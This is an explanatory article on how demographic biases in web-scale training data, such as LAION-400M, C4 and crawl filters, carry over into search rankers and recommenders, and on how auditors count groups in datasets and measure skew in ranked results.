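# How demographic biases in web data carry over into ranking and recommendation models

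## What a learned ranker takes from web data

Search engines, social feeds, online shops and applicant-screening tools all have to order large sets of items. Many now use a learned ranker, a model that learns from data how to score items and then sorts them by score. Much of that data consists of web pages, captioned images, and logs of what people searched for and opened online. This is called web-scale data, and there is too much of it for anyone to inspect item by item. Some ethnic groups, genders, ages and communities appear in it more often than others, and in different contexts. Researchers use the term bias transfer for the passing of such patterns from the data into a model's behaviour.

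Small differences in score can have large effects, because few people read to the end of a list. In *Fairness in Search Systems*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) cite eye-tracking studies in which users looked mainly at the first few results and often trusted them more than the results deserved. A job applicant or small shop ranked thirtieth instead of third may get no response.

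### From a query to an ordered list

Suppose someone types "nurse training" into a search engine that holds 1,000 pages, and the ranker has to score each page. Page A is a course guide that uses "nurse" twice and "training" once. Page B is a woman's account of how she qualified to work on a hospital ward, and it uses neither word. Page C is about teaching a dog to sit, and it uses "training" once.

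The older way is to count matching words. The standard formula, BM25, adds up one term for every query word that the page contains. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give it as:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and IDF is a rarity weight, log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), for a word that occurs in n of N pages. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, limits the reward for repetition, and b, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, sets the penalty for long pages. If 10 pages contain "nurse" and 100 contain "training", the weights are about 4.5 and 2.2. With k₁ at 1.2 and pages of average length, A scores 8.4, C scores 2.2 and B scores 0, so the dog page (C) ranks above the ward page (B).

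Embeddings fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image, user or item, so that a computer can calculate similarity. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their vector lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.8, 0.6), A is (0.6, 0.8), B is (0.96, 0.28) and C is (0, 1), the cosines of A, B and C with the query are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.60. B now ranks above C, even though it shares no words with the query.

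This repair can also introduce gender bias. If a man told the same story in a second version of page B, BM25 would give both versions zero, since the pronoun is not in the query. An embedding model would place them at slightly different points, and if its training text mentioned women beside nursing more often than men, the woman's version may lie a little closer to "nurse training". A gap of 0.01 is enough to decide the order. The model learns to connect "she" with "nurse" the same way it learns to connect "ward" with "nurse", from co-occurrences in the same text.

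An embedding model processes the query and page separately, so a search engine can compute the page embeddings in advance. A cross-encoder reads the two together, which lets every word of the query interact with every word of the page. Xu and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which a fast method picks several hundred or a thousand candidates from the whole collection and a slower, more precise model reorders only those. The second model cannot recover a page that the fast method misses.

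Reranking results with a second model doesn't always help, because what the model learned beforehand can override a good word match. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, a 2026 test with 1,656 queries about the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. BM25, which ranks articles by matching words, scored 0.593. One large reranker added 11.4 percentage points, but a small one made the results worse and, for one query, moved the right article from second place to 60th.

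A recommender is a ranker that needs no search query. It chooses items for a user based on past behaviour, a profile or an instruction. In a common design, every user and every item has an embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings until pairs with a recorded click or high rating score well. If past readers of page A usually opened page B next, B rises for the next reader of A, regardless of what B's text says. Such a model may never process the text, in which case any demographic pattern in it comes from which users clicked on or rated which items.

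The newest method uses a language model as the ranker. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) put an instruction, a query and one document into a single prompt and ask whether the document fits. They compute a score between 0 and 1 from the model's likelihoods for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Other systems give the model a whole list of documents and ask it to put them in order. *Beyond Retrieval* (2025), a paper on biomedical question answering, cites earlier work in which language models did this zero-shot, meaning with no further training on the task.

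Large services combine these methods. Notes on Google's search engine from the US Department of Justice list a measure of page quality, the link-based score PageRank, a click measure called Navboost that uses the most recent 13 months of data, and RankEmbed, a signal that Google trains with a language model. Google combines such signals into one score that sets the order of the links. An outsider who finds a skewed list therefore cannot tell from the list alone which signal skewed it.

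### What enters at each stage of training

Pretraining is the first and most general stage. A text model learns to fill in hidden words or predict the next word across a vast number of crawled pages, without human labels. The choice of pages differs a good deal between models, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) shows for three text retrievers that all start from the language model BERT. RetroMAE continued pretraining on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and Contriever on Wikipedia and a filtered web crawl. E5 also trained on Reddit, Stack Exchange, news, WikiHow and Yahoo Answers, so it learned from a different population of writers.

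Image search depends on pairs of pictures and captions. LAION-400M, a public dataset, holds 400 million such pairs from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Models of the CLIP type learn from the pairs with two networks, one that turns the picture into an embedding and one that does the same for the caption. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Text retrievers often learn in the same way, with a question in place of the picture, and a usual form of the loss is:

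−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

The symbol s⁺ is the similarity of the correct pair, each s⁻ is the similarity of a wrong pair, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. Anything that helps to tell correct pairs from wrong ones lowers the loss. If captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, the model can lower its loss by using apparent gender to match them.

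Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for one task. For text search, that dataset is often MS MARCO. *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) describes it as having 501,233 training queries, more than 8.8 million passages, and one or more passages per query that people have marked as relevant. In that paper, fine-tuning a small reranker on 100,000 of the queries raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.329 to 0.382. Training also requires wrong answers, which the paper takes from passages that an existing ranker placed between 20th and 200th. No one has judged most of these passages, so a relevant one can be treated as wrong, and the new model then learns to rank similar passages lower. Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their embedding models by ignoring any supposed wrong answer that scores more than 0.1 above the right one.

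Commercial search engines can also fine-tune on their own logs. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reported that RankEmbed learned from 70 days of search logs and from the scores of human quality raters. The report followed a US court's September 2025 ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) quotes the ruling's definition of click-and-query data, which covers clicks, hovering with the mouse and returns to the results page.

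Language models write some of the newest training data. Zhang and colleagues used one to write about 150 million training pairs for their embedding models. For search, the language model received a document and five candidate roles for a person who might look for it, picked the most suitable role, and wrote a query to match. The embedding models therefore learn from the queries of imagined users, rather than from questions typed by forum users as earlier models did. The link between a kind of person and a kind of question comes from the language model's pretraining.

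Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers supply examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This stage depends less on crawled pages than pretraining does, and more on the preferences of the people or models who judge the answers. When an employer asks an assistant to sort CVs, both stages affect the ranking, and they may bias it in different directions.

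### Representation bias and association bias

Bias has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022), Ekstrand, Das and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from a target, and keep "fairness" for the moral or legal question of whether the departure wrongs anyone. A restaurant search that favours nearby places is biased in this sense without being unfair.

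Two kinds of bias need separate treatment, because a dataset can have either without the other. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) defines both. Representation bias is the largest gap, across groups, between a group's share of the data and its share in a chosen reference. If the reference is half men and half women, and men appear in 80% of the images, the bias is 0.3. Using a different reference, such as the census or the pool of candidates, can change this figure. Association bias is the largest difference between how often a label occurs with a group and how often it occurs without that group. If 6% of pictures of men and 2% of pictures of women show a pilot, the difference is 0.04. Adding pictures of women from the same source until the sexes are equally represented removes the representation bias but leaves these percentages, and therefore the association bias, unchanged.

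*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured both representation and association across that dataset, using automatic labels of perceived gender and ethnicity. In representation, people labeled White made up about 28% of all the people detected, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, while more than half were left unclassified. Men made up 42% of detected people and women 35%. The study also found associations with crime. Among images whose captions contain words about crime, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was three times what their overall frequency would predict, and the share of men was 57% higher than expected.

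Age bias is clearest in combination with gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women were shown as younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the US census shows no systematic age gap between men and women in the workforce. Older women were also scarce among celebrities on the film site IMDb, where the most common age was in the 20s for women and 40 for men. In text, GPT-2 Large, an early language model, also tended to associate a role with older people when it associated that role with men, with a correlation of 0.87.

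Groups defined by region, religion, dialect or sexual orientation are harder to count because photographs and web pages seldom identify them. In an early case of regional representation bias, studies from the 2000s cited by Ekstrand and colleagues found that search engines indexed too few Chinese pages. For religion, Girrbach and colleagues looked for topics that occur with a group more often than chance. Islam, weapons and the military all ranked near the top for Middle Eastern men. A captioning model wrote the descriptions behind this result and may have added its own associations, so the result is weaker evidence about the web than the crime figures, which are based on the original captions.

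### The channels

Demographic patterns can reach a ranked list by six routes.

- Who appears: a group with few pages or pictures gives the model little to learn from, and the search engine little to return.
- What they appear with: words, objects and settings that often accompany a group pull its embeddings towards them.
- Who wrote, labelled or clicked: captions, relevance labels and clicks record the judgement of the people who supplied them, who are seldom a cross-section of the public.
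- What filters removed: software that cleans a crawl can discard one group's pages more often than another's.
- What later training added: fine-tuning labels, model-written queries and post-training judgements can strengthen a pattern, weaken it or reverse it.
- What the ranker's own output adds: people click on what they see, and those clicks become training data for the next version.

Clicks deserve particular suspicion. Fang and colleagues point out that a missing click can mean either that the user did not want the item or that the user never saw it, and the log does not show which. An item that starts low in the ranking gets few clicks simply because few users see it.

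### Why deleting the demographic field does not help much

Most rankers have no field for gender, ethnicity or age, so withholding these attributes cannot remove bias from them. They work on text, pixels and clicks, which contain many proxies. A proxy is a feature, such as a name, a topic or a style of writing, that is not a demographic attribute but carries information about one.

A proxy can restore much of a bias after the group field is deleted. Suppose past ratings favoured one of two equally large groups by 10 points for no good reason, and a first name indicates the right group nine times in ten. A model that sees only the name will predict a 9-point advantage for names typical of the favoured group and a 1-point advantage for the others. The predicted advantage then averages 8.2 points for the favoured group and 1.8 for the other. Deleting the group field has cut the gap from 10 points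 to 6.4, and adding a second proxy, such as a school or a sports club, would widen it again.

Language style can also carry demographic bias into a recommender. *Stereotyping in the digital age* (2020) scored the language of 1,095 speakers at TED, a conference series that publishes its talks online, for features typical of women or men and of younger or older people. Talks with language more typical of women had more views, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The style scores also predicted viewers' ratings of a talk, even after the analysis controlled for the speaker's actual gender and age. A recommender trained on those views and ratings could favour one style over another without any data on gender.

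Proxies can also form chains. In an example from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, a model may link pilots to men even if the dataset shows men and women as pilots equally often, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Removing every such link would require making the model blind to gender, and it might then be unable to tell a caption about a mother from one about a father, which it needs to do when someone searches for pictures of mothers.

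## Counting who appears in the training data

The most direct way to look for bias is to examine the training data. An auditor finds the people in it, labels the demographic group each person appears to belong to, checks the labels, calculates each group's share, and then sees how the shares change when captions contain particular words. One person could do this for a thousand photographs, but LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, so software has to do nearly all of the work, and its mistakes end up in the counts.

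### Finding and labelling the people

LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the images has to download them before the links stop working. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that held about 376 million pairs, or 90.7% of the original. They ran an object detector, YOLO11, on every image to draw a box around each person. A human annotator checked 200 of the images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. The team then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This removed small background figures from the count and left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

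Because 200 million boxes are too many to label by hand, the researchers had three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, sort 3 million boxes into male, female, mixed and unclear. They chose 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with some exceptions for the rare "mixed" label, and used them to fine-tune a smaller classifier, which then labelled the full set.

Labeling ethnicity took an extra step, in which the researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms and collected a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the candidates for the Black group but only 2.7% of those for the Latino group. The classifier's Latino training examples therefore came only from the small minority of candidates that all three models labeled Latino.

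All these labels record how a person looks in a picture, which may differ from how that person identifies. The audit uses only two gender labels and does not label age.

Human labelling is slower but gives a useful comparison. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues collected human labels for 35,347 people in 18,889 images from Google Conceptual Captions, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images. Three workers judged each person. They saw only the cropped figure when judging age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so that backgrounds such as a kitchen or a football pitch could not influence them. In the resulting annotations, known as PHASE, 63.6% of the people are labelled as men and 35.1% as women. White people make up 62.5%, and no other ethnic group exceeds about 10%. The differences are larger when attributes are combined, with 13,651 people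 labelled as White men and 823 as Black women.

### How far to trust the labels

The usual check is to have people label a sample and see how often they agree with the software. Raw agreement flatters the software, because two labellers who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 70% of images and would agree on 17% by guessing, kappa is 0.53 / 0.83, or about 0.64. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

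Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images. Average agreement between a person and the classifier was 0.638, and agreement between the two people was 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as good as a second person, and hiring more people would not help much. But 0.654 is low, and the classifier can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. The classifier and the people never disagreed about whether someone was male or female. They disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The two people also disagreed with each other over these groups.

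PHASE shows how much this varies by attribute. The kappa here is a version for more than two labellers.

| Attribute | Categories | All three workers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |

Even the 0.41 for ethnicity may overstate how much workers would agree if their backgrounds were more varied. Of the 84 workers who described themselves, 74% came from the United States and 20% from India, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that similar backgrounds helped them agree. Counts by ethnicity in web images therefore depend a good deal on who labels the images, although counts of men and women are fairly reliable.

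Classifier errors distort counts most for small groups. Suppose 2% of the people in a dataset are Middle Eastern, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also mislabels 2% of everyone else as Middle Eastern. The measured share will be 3.8%, nearly twice the true share, because the 2% error rate applies to a much larger group. The same errors would understate an association between Middle Eastern people and crime captions. If the true share among people with crime captions were 6%, three times the overall share, the measured share would be 7.3%, only about twice the measured overall share.

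The classifier labeled the ethnicity of more than half of the boxes in LAION-400M "unclear", so the White share depends on whether those boxes are counted. It is about 28% of all boxes but more than 56% of those with an ethnic label. The true White share is probably higher still, because in tests the classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than people from other groups. It may also label Black people "unclear" disproportionately often, because its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together.

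The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between datasets. Garcia and colleagues concluded that their crawled images were less balanced than MSCOCO, a smaller, hand-annotated dataset, because the gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points in the crawled images and 23.7 in MSCOCO. But the MSCOCO shares, 47.4% men and 23.7% women, add up to only 71%, so more than a quarter of its people had neither label. Among people with a label, MSCOCO is less balanced, with 2 men for each woman compared with 1.8 in the crawled images. The skin-tone comparison reverses in the same way, with about 7.5 lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned one in MSCOCO and about 5 in the crawled images.

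A deeper problem is that the audit looks for stereotypes in web data with models that themselves learned from web data. Girrbach and colleagues tested the detector on two datasets with human labels and found only small differences between groups, with men slightly easier to detect in one dataset and women in the other. Bias is harder to rule out in the classifiers. The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The ethnicity classifier learned the Middle Eastern group from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of these are likely to be news photographs. If it learned what news photographs look like as well as what the people look like, it would apply the label too often to exactly the pictures whose captions mention arrests and bombings.

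The sample of 648 images cannot rule this out, because the researchers balanced it by gender and ethnicity, not by caption type. Anyone repeating the audit would only need to have people label a few hundred of the crime images to settle the question.

### Shares around chosen words

Once every group has a baseline share, the auditor picks a set of words, takes the images whose captions contain them, and computes the shares again. The measure is the relative change:

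relative change = (share among people with the chosen words / baseline share) − 1

If a group makes up 5% of all labelled people and 15.3% of those with crime captions, the ratio is 3.06 and the relative change is +206%. These shares are invented, but +206% is the actual size of the threefold rise for Middle Eastern people in LAION-400M. Besides the 57% rise for men, the audit found rises of 51% for Black people, 20% for Southeast Asian people, 19% for Latino people and 13% for South Asian people, and falls of 22% for both White and East Asian people.

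A large relative increase can involve only a small share of a group. If 50,000 of a million labelled people are Middle Eastern and 10,000 of the million have a crime caption, then at +206%, 1,530 of those 10,000 are Middle Eastern. That is 3% of the Middle Eastern group, against 0.9% of everyone else. The association is strong, but 97% of the group has no crime caption. Relative figures also make changes in large groups look small. White people are more than half of those with an ethnic label, so a 22% fall in their share is a loss of roughly 12 percentage points, which is larger than the Middle Eastern group's 10-point gain in the example.

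The word list needs checking as much as the labels do. Some of the 63 words Girrbach and colleagues used, such as "murderer" and "thief", are hard to misread, but the list also includes "battery", "suspect" and "conviction", so a picture of a man holding a car battery could be counted by mistake. A caption containing "arrest" may describe a picture of the suspect, the police officer or the lawyer. Such mistakes probably add noise more than they favour one group, but checking this requires reading a sample.

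A second measure that does not depend on crime words showed a similar pattern. The researchers scored the sentiment of the captions with VADER, a tool that rates text by its positive and negative words, and excluded neutral captions. Captions were negative for 33% of men and 21% of women. The Middle Eastern group had the highest rate, at 40%. By contrast, hate speech was more common in captions of women, although the detector was built to find hatred of women and many of its high scores went to pornography.

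Counting by country can also mislead. LAION-400M captions mention China most often, with 1.78 million images, slightly ahead of France and the United States. But only 24% of the images that mention China show a person, compared with 36% for the United States. A dataset can therefore contain many images of a country's products and buildings but relatively few of its people.

The same method works on text, with paragraphs in place of images. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a large collection of cleaned English web pages used to train many language models. They found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive in paragraphs containing "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering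 model trained on C4 also tended to associate "Jewish" with flattering answers and "Arab" with unflattering ones. This is consistent with the data causing the bias, but results from a single model cannot prove it. A later section describes a stronger test across thousands of words in LAION-400M, where the counts predict much of the models' gender bias.

### Age, gender and the census

The shares so far compare one part of a dataset with the whole dataset. They show that a group appears more often around some words than around others, but not whether these differences match the real population or are exaggerated on the web. Answering that requires a reference from outside the web. For age, the census provides one because it records dates of birth.

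Guilbeault and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to show that women look younger than men across online media. For the main dataset, they searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and kept the first 100 results for each. Three coders from a pool of 6,392 placed each face in one of seven age bands. They rated women 0.37 of a band younger than men. The gap was still 0.29 in searches that named the gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", so women do not look younger simply because they appear under different jobs.

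Coders could still have guessed women's ages too low. Photographs of celebrities avoid this problem because their ages can be calculated from public birthdays and the dates of the pictures. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These figures come from an industry with its own casting habits, so they are weaker evidence about people outside it, such as doctors or neighbours.

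The researchers then matched 867 of their categories to occupations in the US census. The census figures gave age by gender only for five broad industries, not for single occupations, and covered 2019 to 2023. In three of the five (sales, services, and production and transport), women were older than men in every year, but Google Images showed men as older. The images reversed the real difference rather than exaggerating it, which makes this the best evidence in the study that the web distorts reality. The comparison is still coarse because it uses only five industries, and the searches date from August 2020.

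Men also looked older than women more often in jobs with higher status and higher pay, but this effect is slight. The correlations are 0.08 for status and 0.11 for earnings, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation or less. Both are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

For text, the study examined nine language models, from Word2Vec (2013) to GPT-4. For GPT-2 Large, the researchers wrote fifty sentences about men and the same fifty about women, then fifty about young people and fifty about old people. They measured which sentences each social category was closer to in the model's embeddings. "Chairman of the board" was closer to the sentences about old people and men, and "secretary" was closer to those about young people and women. The other eight models showed the same pattern, even though their training data came from different sources and years.

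In November 2023 the team tested whether these pictures change what people believe. They recruited 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished the task. Each participant went through 22 occupations. One group searched Google for a picture of someone in the occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars before giving its estimates. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

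That figure overstates the search engine's influence, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may pick a young woman. The control group, which saw no pictures, is a fairer baseline. Its members guessed ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. The gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had searched for pictures, so the images added to a belief that mostly existed already. The more strongly the control group linked a job with men, the older they thought the ideal recruit should be, with a correlation of 0.58.

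In the last part of the study, in June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write resumes for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. They collected 20 resumes for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

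ChatGPT then scored the resumes from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years that comes to 1.2 points, a small difference that can still decide the order when many applicants have nearly the same score. Among the youngest applicants, women scored above men. The scores are limited as evidence because ChatGPT had written the resumes it scored. Older applicants' resumes would also usually list more experience, which an employer might reasonably reward. The resumes themselves are cleaner evidence, since only the name varied.

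### What filters remove

Everything in LAION-400M had already passed a test. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP model to compare each picture with its caption, and discarded the pair if the cosine similarity fell below 0.3. An audit of the finished dataset therefore counts survivors, and cannot tell whether a group is rare because the web has few pictures of it or because the filter threw them out. To separate the two, an auditor needs the pass rate of each group, meaning the percentage of its items that the filter keeps:

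share after = share before × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

The audits below date from 2021 to 2024. Their pass rates apply to the filters of that period and should not be taken as figures for the crawls behind current models, but the same method can be used on any filter.

C4 was built with a crude filter that deleted every page containing even one word from a list originally meant to keep obscenities out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly about sex, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive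 or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages. Most of the pages they read did contain offensive or sexual material, but the filter also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

Removal rates also varied widely by dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English accounts for 0.07% of pages in the finished C4.

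Working backwards with the formula puts African American English's share before the blocklist at about 0.11%. The blocklist therefore reduced a share that was already small, and most of the scarcity had other causes. One may be the measurement, because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, and a writer who uses African American English on Twitter may well use standard spelling and grammar on a web page. The server locations suggest another cause. Just over half of the pages came from servers in the United States, and for every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India and 3 from Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Sites often rent servers abroad, so those two figures are probably too low.

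Later filters were trained on example texts. To select pages for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a set of reference texts from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their reference texts were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29, so a fairly narrow group helped define what counted as good writing.

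To see whose writing the filter scored highest, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Larger schools and schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored slightly higher. The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local house prices, or with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the differences between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

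From these numbers, the filter seems to have favored the topics and impersonal tone of professional news rather than detecting poor or rural students directly. Some schools teach that tone more than others. Accuracy does not justify the preference, because the filter gave similar scores to news sites that fact-checkers rated as reliable and those they rated as unreliable.

CLIP is also used to filter image data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran the standard CLIP filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption are most similar. It kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, a higher share than for any other language, as expected since CLIP learned from English. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest shares. The filter mostly kept a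 smaller share of pairs from sites with non-Western country domains than from sites with Western ones. It also kept a smaller share of pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people than of pairs whose captions mentioned other identities.

Filtering widened the gender gap. In about 11,000 images with a single face, software found 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. A small difference in pass rates, roughly 29% for men and 25% for women, would produce that change. Older women passed less often than older men, and boys less often than girls. At a given age, the gender that was already scarcer tended to lose a larger share of its images, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

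That rule did not hold for ethnicity. About 67% of the faces were of White people, but the filter kept a smaller percentage of them than of Latino or Black faces. The percentage was lowest for Asian faces. The researchers assigned each face to a group by how close its CLIP embedding was to those of reference photographs of people who had stated their ethnicity. The filtering and the measurement therefore used the same kind of model, so the circularity problem applies here too.

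The filter also changed which words appear with each group. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men. A filter that favors pairs matching the associations CLIP has already learned will strengthen association bias as well as representation bias. Hong and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because some communities may post on sites with better captions. Stock-photo agencies, which write careful captions to sell pictures, had the highest pass rates of any type of site. Testing the cause would require changing only the person in a picture and checking whether the score changed.

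All three audits depended on access that outsiders seldom have. Dodge and colleagues had a copy of C4 without the blocklist, Hong and colleagues could rerun the CLIP filter on the raw pool, and Gururangan and colleagues had to reconstruct a filter that OpenAI had described but not released. A team that builds its own ranker can avoid this problem by storing a random sample of what each filter rejects, with the score and source of each item. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an open multilingual language model, argues that crawling first and filtering later usually loses the record of who wrote each item, which makes the collection very difficult to document afterwards.

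## Measuring demographic skew in search results

Counting people in the training data shows what a ranker could have learned, but an auditor has to count the groups in its top results to find out how it ranks them. Skew is the difference between a group's share of the first ten or twenty results and its share in a reference distribution, which is the set of group shares the auditor chooses for comparison.

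### Choosing the reference distribution

Suppose a recruiter searches a database for engineers, and three of the first ten people in the list are women. The table uses invented figures to compare this list with four references. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of women's share of the list to their share in the reference. Zero means the two shares match, and a negative number means women's share of the list is lower than in the reference.

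| Reference | Women's share of it | Women's skew in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −0.51 |
| Census of the workforce | 40% | −0.29 |
| Qualified candidates | 30% | 0 |
| Everyone in the database | 20% | +0.41 |

The list has too few women, the right number or too many, and the counting is correct every time.

Equal shares of men and women make sense when gender has no bearing on the question. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) applies them to queries such as "how important is a governor?", because a page of results about male governors could reinforce the idea that governing is a man's job. But equal shares ignore real differences in the subject, as in a search for medieval popes, which should return men.

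In hiring, the usual reference is the pool of qualified candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used it at LinkedIn and counted every member who met the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. By this standard, a qualified woman should be as likely to appear near the top as a qualified man. In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn's ordinary ranking met the standard in only 33% of searches. But this measure can miss bias that arose earlier. If women list fewer of their skills than equally able men do, fewer of them match the criteria, so women's share of the pool falls and the measure doesn't detect the resulting skew.

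The best way to find the cause of a skew is to compare the results with the whole collection, because any difference must come from the query or the ranker. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) separated the effects of the input data and the ranking system for political searches on Twitter and found that both contributed significantly. The collection is a flawed target, though, because it can have gaps of its own. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in which search systems ranked Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors. Rewarding systems for matching Wikipedia's existing share of articles about each group would have rewarded them for reproducing its gaps.

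Another view is that search results should reflect the world as it is. Someone who looks up a profession to learn about it gets a false impression from an artificially balanced page, and few people have asked search companies to correct society. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* describes a related principle, search neutrality, under which results should depend on relevance alone. Ranking by relevance alone would not make results match the world, however, because the web is a poor sample of it, as the reversed age gaps in Google Images showed. Matching results to the census, like balancing them, therefore requires correcting the ranking. The census also records the effects of past discrimination, so results that matched it would continue to show those effects.

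The organisers of the Wikipedia competition set a compromise target for each query by averaging the group shares among relevant articles with world population shares for location, and with equal shares for gender. If 20% of the relevant biographies are about women, the target is 35%. The organisers admit that nobody knows what the shares would be in a world without bias, so the halfway point is a convention. An auditor who doubts it can compare the same list with two references and report both results, with almost no extra work.

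### From a list to a number

Geyik and colleagues define skew for lists of people as:

Skew@k = ln (group's share of the top k / group's share in the reference)

MaxSkew@k is the largest value across the groups, and MinSkew@k the smallest. With seven men in the top ten and an evenly split pool, men's skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, and women's is ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. MaxSkew@10 is therefore 0.34. The logarithm gives doubling and halving the same size with opposite signs. (In the paper's own example, men have half their desired share and the skew is given as −0.3. That is the base-10 logarithm; the formula gives −0.69.)

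A single list is weak evidence of bias, because a ranker that filled ten places by tossing a coin would give seven or more to the same gender about one time in three. Averaging MaxSkew over many lists would still make this ranker look biased, with a mean of about 0.21, because MaxSkew measures only the most overrepresented group and so never falls below zero. To learn whether a ranker favours men, an auditor should average men's share over many queries, so that chance differences cancel out.

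The formula also fails when a group is missing from the top k, since zero has no logarithm. Rampisela (2025) writes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers often propose and reuse fairness measures without establishing which lists get the best and worst scores, or when the calculation fails.

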